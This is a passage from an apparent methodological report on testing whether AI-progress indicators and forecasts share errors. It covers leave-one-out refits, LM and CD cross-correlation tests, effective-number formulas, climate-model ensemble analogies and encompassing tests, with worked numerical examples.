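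The correction must also be made separately from other changes, unlike METR's new tasks, which entered the AI Futures Project's April 2026 forecasts together with results for new models. Corrections of typing or arithmetic errors are better evidence than a developer's new figure for its own model, which two independent databases might both adopt. The test can only use errors that someone has already found.

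### Leaving out one source at a time

Finally, an analyst can remove each source, fit the model again and see how far the forecast moves. It is important to remove whole sources and not just single indicators. Suppose a forecaster averages five estimates of when AI will reach some milestone, and three of them use METR's data:

| Estimate | Source | Date | Average without this estimate | Average without this source |
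|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | METR | 2028 | 2030.5 | 2032.5 |
| B | METR | 2028 | 2030.5 | 2032.5 |
| C | METR | 2029 | 2030.25 | 2032.5 |
| D | Company revenue | 2031 | 2029.75 | 2029.75 |
| E | Expert survey | 2034 | 2029 | 2029 |

The average of all five estimates is 2030. Removing METR as a source moves it by two and a half years. Leaving out one estimate at a time makes the forecast look more stable, because no single omission moves the average by more than a year.

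The ECI would be a good candidate for this test. Fourteen of its 59 benchmarks use scores that developers reported themselves, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose results that make their models look better. Refitting the index without those 14 benchmarks would show how much they affect it. Most of them are older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, so the scores of early models would probably change most, which would also change the estimated rate of progress since then. Some early models might no longer have the four scores they need to stay in the index.

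The analyst needs the data and code to refit the model, and enough sources to support a forecast after one is removed. In the example, removing METR leaves only two estimates, so the new average of 2032.5 is not necessarily better than 2030. A large shift means the forecast depends on the removed source, but that source could still be the most accurate.

A small shift can be misleading too. If two sources share an error, removing only one may barely change the forecast because the other still contains the error. Removing sources in pairs helps, as it did when climate researchers left out tree rings and the questionable lake records together. With five sources, there are only ten pairs to try. But if every source relies on the assumption that recent growth in compute will continue, the forecast could barely move in any of these tests and still be years too early.

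## Tests of whether errors move together

Indicators that share an error should tend to be too high together and too low together. Economists and climate scientists have tests for this that need only the series themselves, so an analyst can run them even when there is no record of where the indicators came from. However, most AI series are still too short for the tests to be reliable.

### Why rising series seem related

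Two series that both rise, or both fall, will correlate strongly whatever they measure. In *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, Yule (1926) used the example of the death rate and the Church of England's share of marriages, which both fell between 1866 and 1911, though nobody thinks that church weddings cause deaths.

Unrelated series can appear related even without a steady trend. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random change. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks with 50 values each. A standard test at the 5% level found a relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs. When they tried to explain one random walk with five others, the test found a relationship 96% of the time.

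Using the changes from one value to the next mostly solved the problem, reducing false findings to 8% for pairs of random walks. Granger and Newbold also describe a regression that explained 99% of the variation in British consumption between 1947 and 1962, but none of the variation in its yearly changes. They recommended using changes for series that move smoothly, though not as a universal rule. When they added measurement noise to the random walks, tests on the changes gave false findings about twice as often as they should have. AI indicators have a lot of measurement noise, and an overestimate in one quarter raises that quarter's measured growth and lowers the next quarter's.

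An analyst of AI indicators should therefore take logarithms first, then either use growth rates or subtract a straight-line trend and keep the residuals (the distances from the line). Residuals that persist from quarter to quarter contain less information than the same number of independent residuals. If each residual has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, in both series, a formula that Granger and Newbold cite implies that 16 quarters contain only as much information as 9.6 independent ones.

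Neither method helps with ratios that have the same denominator. Karl Pearson described this problem in 1897 and called it spurious correlation. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, considers two ratios, X₁/X₃ and X₂/X₃, where the three quantities are unrelated. The correlation between the ratios is approximately

v₃²/√((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²))

where each v is a quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean. If all three quantities vary equally, the correlation is 0.5. If the denominator varies twice as much as the others, it is 0.8. An analyst who divides both AI revenue and electricity use by the stock of H100-equivalents would get such a correlation, and an error in the stock would enter both ratios. It is better to test the quantities before dividing them.

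### Two tests on the residuals

Suppose there are N series covering T periods, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the residuals of series i and j. The economists Trevor Breusch and Adrian Pagan proposed adding up the squares of these correlations:

LM = T × Σ rᵢⱼ²

The sum covers each pair once. If the residuals are unrelated and T is large, LM follows a chi-squared distribution with N(N − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, one for each pair.

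Pesaran (2004), in *General Diagnostic Tests for Cross Section Dependence in Panels*, proposed adding up the correlations themselves:

CD = √(2T/(N(N − 1))) × Σ rᵢⱼ

If the residuals are unrelated, CD approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose three AI indicators cover 16 quarters, and their residuals have correlations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The squared correlations add up to 0.5, so LM is 16 × 0.5 = 8.0. With three degrees of freedom, unrelated series would give a value at least this high about 4.6% of the time. The correlations themselves add up to 1.2, so CD is √(32/6) × 1.2 = 2.77. Unrelated series would give a CD at least this far from zero about 0.6% of the time.

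CD gives the stronger result because all three correlations are positive. LM ignores their signs, so it gives the same result for very different patterns:

| Residual correlations | LM | Probability if unrelated | CD | Probability if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 8.0 | 4.6% | 2.77 | 0.6% |
| 0.5, 0.4, −0.3 | 8.0 | 4.6% | 1.39 | 17% |
| 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 8.0 | 4.6% | 0 | 100% |

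A shared error usually pushes indicators in the same direction, which makes CD the better test for it. But CD can miss dependence when positive and negative correlations cancel. Pesaran doubted that this would matter much in practice, though it could in AI, where researchers calculate some indicators by subtraction. For example, if they overestimate the growth of training compute, they will underestimate the rate of algorithmic progress, so the errors in those two estimates would be negatively correlated. It therefore makes sense to run both tests.

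LM has a different weakness, which is that it gives too many false alarms when there are many series and few periods. Pesaran simulated unrelated series and tested them at the 5% level. With 10 periods, the tests found dependence this often:

| Number of series | LM | CD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| 20 | 37% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 98% | 6.1% |

Even unrelated series have nonzero correlations by chance, and squaring makes them all positive. The LM test corrects for this, but slightly too little when the series are short, and the shortfall adds up over hundreds of pairs.

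The shortfall can also matter with only three series. According to a note in the later published version of Pesaran's *General diagnostic tests for cross-sectional dependence in panels*, the average squared correlation between unrelated series depends on how many trend terms the analyst has fitted. With a straight line fitted to 16 quarters, the average is 1/14, not 1/16. Replacing 16 with 14 in the example reduces LM to 7.0, which has a probability of 7.2% and is no longer significant at the 5% level. CD falls to 2.59, with a probability of 1%.

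Both tests assume that residuals don't depend on earlier residuals. If they do, the analyst can include each series' own past values when fitting the trend. CD still works if a series becomes more volatile or its dependence on its past values changes, as long as its average level doesn't shift. A new version of a benchmark can easily shift that level.

### Turning correlations into an effective number

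A significant test result shows that residuals are related, but not how much evidence the relationship costs. One way to estimate this uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of series. The eigenvalues show how the variation divides among separate patterns. For N unrelated series, every eigenvalue is 1. For N copies of one series, a single eigenvalue is N and the rest are 0. The effective number is

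n_eff = (Σλ)²/Σλ²

where λ is each eigenvalue in turn. In the example the eigenvalues are 1.81, 0.71 and 0.48, so the effective number is 9/4, or 2.25.

The formula at the start of this report gives only 1.67 for three indicators with an average correlation of 0.4. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the eigenvalue formula becomes n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ²), while the earlier formula uses ρ instead of ρ². For 20 indicators with a correlation of 0.2, the eigenvalue formula gives 11.4 and the earlier one gives 4.2. The results differ because the formulas measure different things. The eigenvalue number is a reasonable measure of how varied a set of indicators is, but the smaller number is the appropriate one for judging how accurate their average is. *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field* (1999), a paper on weather and climate data, similarly describes two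 measures and recommends different combinations of them for different significance tests.

Short series also make the eigenvalue number too low, because chance correlations look like dependence. Ten unrelated indicators observed for 16 quarters would give a value of about six instead of ten. An analyst should therefore compare the result with the value that unrelated series of the same length would give, rather than with the number of indicators.

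### Twenty-four climate models

The best-known use of effective numbers outside economics is in climate modelling. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (2010), Pennell and Reichler compared 24 models with observations from 1979 to 1999. They mapped each model's errors for 35 quantities, such as rainfall and air temperature, and calculated how similar the maps were.

The models' errors had a lot in common. For rainfall, even the error map of the model least like the others had a correlation of 0.52 with the average error map. Pennell and Reichler removed this common pattern to look for other similarities. The 24 models then counted as roughly eight independent models (7.5 by the eigenvalue method and about 9 by another). Adding another model would have increased the information by only 1–1.5%, compared with 4.2% if the models had been independent.

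Shared computer code explained only a little of this. In each of the nine most similar pairs, the models came from the same research centre or shared code, but leaving out six of these models raised the effective number by less than 10%. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (2019) that research groups also share literature, ideas and evaluation data. The same kind of sharing could make AI forecasts alike, even if no two of them used the same spreadsheet.

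Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, objected that counting eight independent models would justify far too much confidence. If eight models gave independent estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, all eight would miss on the same side only once in 128 times. The models' full range, 2.1 to 4.4°C, would then have a more than 99% chance of containing the true value. They found this unrealistic because all climate models share some limitations.

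They argued that any discussion of independence should start from its definition in probability theory. Two estimates A and B of a quantity S are conditionally independent, given S, if

P(A and B | S) = P(A | S) × P(B | S)

In other words, someone who already knew S would learn nothing more about A from seeing B. If S is the true climate, the models fail this test because they share biases, so Annan and Hargreaves also suggested other ways to apply the definition to climate models. The definition does not measure how far apart the estimates are. Two very accurate models will give similar answers, and a method that discounts similar models would penalise them for their accuracy. Annan and Hargreaves also treat independence as depending partly on what the researcher knows. A researcher who doesn't know how B's error relates to A's must treat them as independent, even if someone with better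 information would not.

Pennell and Reichler measured errors against observations, but then removed the error that the models had in common. This is a sensible way to study how the models differ, but it leaves out the error that averaging can't reduce. When they left the common error in, the eigenvalue method gave only three to four effective models. With three or four independent estimates, the full range would contain the truth 75% to 88% of the time, which is much easier to believe. Even three or four may be too many for judging the average. The correlations between pairs of models were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and at 0.5 the formula for averages makes 24 models equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones.

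The same mistake would be easy to make with AI benchmarks. An analyst who subtracted the score that the ECI predicts for each model, then tested whether the remaining errors correlate, would also subtract any error common to all the benchmarks, since the index includes it. The test could find only errors shared by some of the benchmarks, such as the mathematics ones.

It would also use the wrong baseline. If the index were a simple average of 17 equally noisy benchmarks, subtracting it would make the residuals of unrelated benchmarks correlate at about −1/16. With 50 models, CD would then be about −5, which would look highly significant but come entirely from the subtraction. The analyst could avoid this by simulating benchmarks with independent errors, fitting the index to them and comparing the results with the real data.

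### Does a second forecast add anything?

For forecasts with known outcomes, an encompassing test asks whether a second forecast improves on the first. Let y be the outcome and f₁ and f₂ the two forecasts. The analyst collects many past cases and estimates the weight w in

y − f₁ = w(f₂ − f₁) + u

where u is the error that remains. If w is zero, the first forecast encompasses the second, meaning that the second adds nothing useful. The second econometric forecast that was not worth having, in Clemen's review, is an example.

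If neither forecast is biased, the best weight is

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the forecasts' typical errors and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose one forecaster typically misses by four months and another by six. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the less accurate forecast should get a weight of 0.23. If the correlation is 0.67, it should get none.

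The test measures a forecast's usefulness, not its independence. Two equally accurate forecasts each get a weight of 0.5 unless their errors are identical. That weight makes the second forecast look very valuable, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the two would reduce the typical error by only 2.5%. An analyst should therefore report the improvement in accuracy along with the weight.

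The test also needs a lot of outcomes. For two equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the test needs about 31 outcomes to have an 80% chance of showing that the second forecast helps. With a correlation of 0.9, it needs about 150. Long-range forecasts make this harder because the periods they cover overlap. If a forecaster makes a two-year forecast every quarter, 16 forecasts cover less than six years, or about three separate two-year periods.

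No AGI timeline could pass or fail such a test yet. Forecasts of next year's time horizon or benchmark scores are better suited to it because their outcomes are known soon. However, a forecaster who adds useful information about next year's benchmarks may not add any about AGI.

### What 16 quarters can show

Sixteen quarters is about as much history as many AI indicators have. The table gives rough chances that CD would detect a real correlation at the 5% level in that time. They come from a normal approximation, and assume that every pair of series has the same correlation and that the analyst has subtracted a straight-line trend:

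| True correlation | 2 series | 3 series | 5 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 70% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 95% | Over 99% |

The test would probably detect strong dependence among several indicators, but it would often miss weaker dependence that still matters. If three indicators' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of the three indicators is only as informative as the average of 2.1 independent ones. The test would miss a correlation of this size about three times in four, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 18 years of quarterly data.

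Adding series improves the CD test's ability to detect dependence more than adding periods does. Pesaran simulated very weak dependence, with an average correlation of about 0.04, over 20 periods. The test detected it 11% of the time with five series and over 99% of the time with 100. AI forecasters can't easily add series, because they have only a few main indicators, and including others derived from these would guarantee a positive result.

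A test that finds no dependence is therefore weak evidence of independence. Reporting an interval is more informative. If two series have a residual correlation of 0.4 over 16 quarters, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.76. The data would be consistent with no dependence at all, or with so much that the two indicators together provide little more information than one.

Real AI data are worse than the table assumes, because a benchmark's maintainers may release a new version, change the software that runs the models or replace the AI model that grades the answers. Costa cites a study in which a different AI grader gave the same answers different scores. If two unrelated indicators changed in this way in the same quarter, and both jumped by three times their normal quarterly variation, that quarter alone would create a correlation of about 0.35 between their growth rates. Analysts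 should repeat the test without any quarter in which a method changed.

Using individual AI models instead of quarters would provide more observations, but only if the same models have all the measurements. In Costa's audit, only seven systems had both a compute figure and a time horizon. After removing the trend over time, a test on seven systems would detect a correlation of 0.4 only about 10% of the time. Those seven also aren't a random sample, because whether a compute figure exists depends on the developer's disclosure policy and the model's release date. Costa warns against treating the missing figures as missing by chance.

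One remedy Costa lists is to measure a fixed panel of open-weight models repeatedly. If METR measured the 35 open-weight systems in the audit, 42 systems would have both measurements, and the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 would rise to about 75%. The results would still apply mostly to open-weight models, which might differ from the closed models that matter most to many forecasts.

### Shared errors and common causes look the same

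Even with perfect data, none of these tests alone can distinguish a shared error from a common cause. Suppose the residuals of three indicators have a pairwise correlation of 0.4. The indicators' errors are independent and they count as three sources if a real change in AI progress explains all of the correlation, but they count as only 1.67 sources if a mistake in a shared dataset explains it. LM, CD and the eigenvalues would be the same in both cases. Encompassing tests are closer to what forecasters need because they use actual outcomes, but a real surprise can still make forecasters err together.

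Removing a trend can also remove most of the evidence about a common cause. Whitfill and colleagues plotted OpenAI's compute for research and training against the time horizons of its models from 2018 to 2025. On a logarithmic scale, both were nearly straight lines with almost the same slope. Steady growth in both fits their theory, in which the time horizon grows in proportion to growth in compute, although the theory doesn't require equal slopes. But two unrelated exponential trends could look the same, and subtracting the trend lines leaves little to test.

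Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for variation in compute that wasn't tied to the passage of time. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families each include models of several sizes, which their developers trained with nearly the same methods. Within these families, models trained with more compute tended to have longer time horizons, and a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. This is much stronger evidence of a common cause than two quantities rising over time, because improvements in training methods can't easily explain it. But it covers only two families, and many of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. Whitfill and colleagues also acknowledge that other theories would fit the same results.

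A slowdown in compute would provide a more direct test. Their model predicts that if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would also grow half as fast. If separately measured indicators all slowed after developers had verifiably bought fewer chips, they would likely share a common cause. If only the indicators that use a particular database slowed, the database would be the first thing to check.

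An indicator from a separate source can also help, as surveys of firms did for corruption ratings. Suppose indicators A and B use the same dataset and C doesn't, and all three respond equally to real progress. If the residuals of A and B correlate at 0.5, but each correlates with C at only 0.3, real progress accounts for 0.3 and the shared dataset for 0.2. The errors of A and B would have a correlation of 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. With 16 quarters of data, though, the standard error of that gap of 0.2 would be almost 0.3, so an analyst would need far more data, or a record of where the numbers came from, to be confident that the dataset was responsible.
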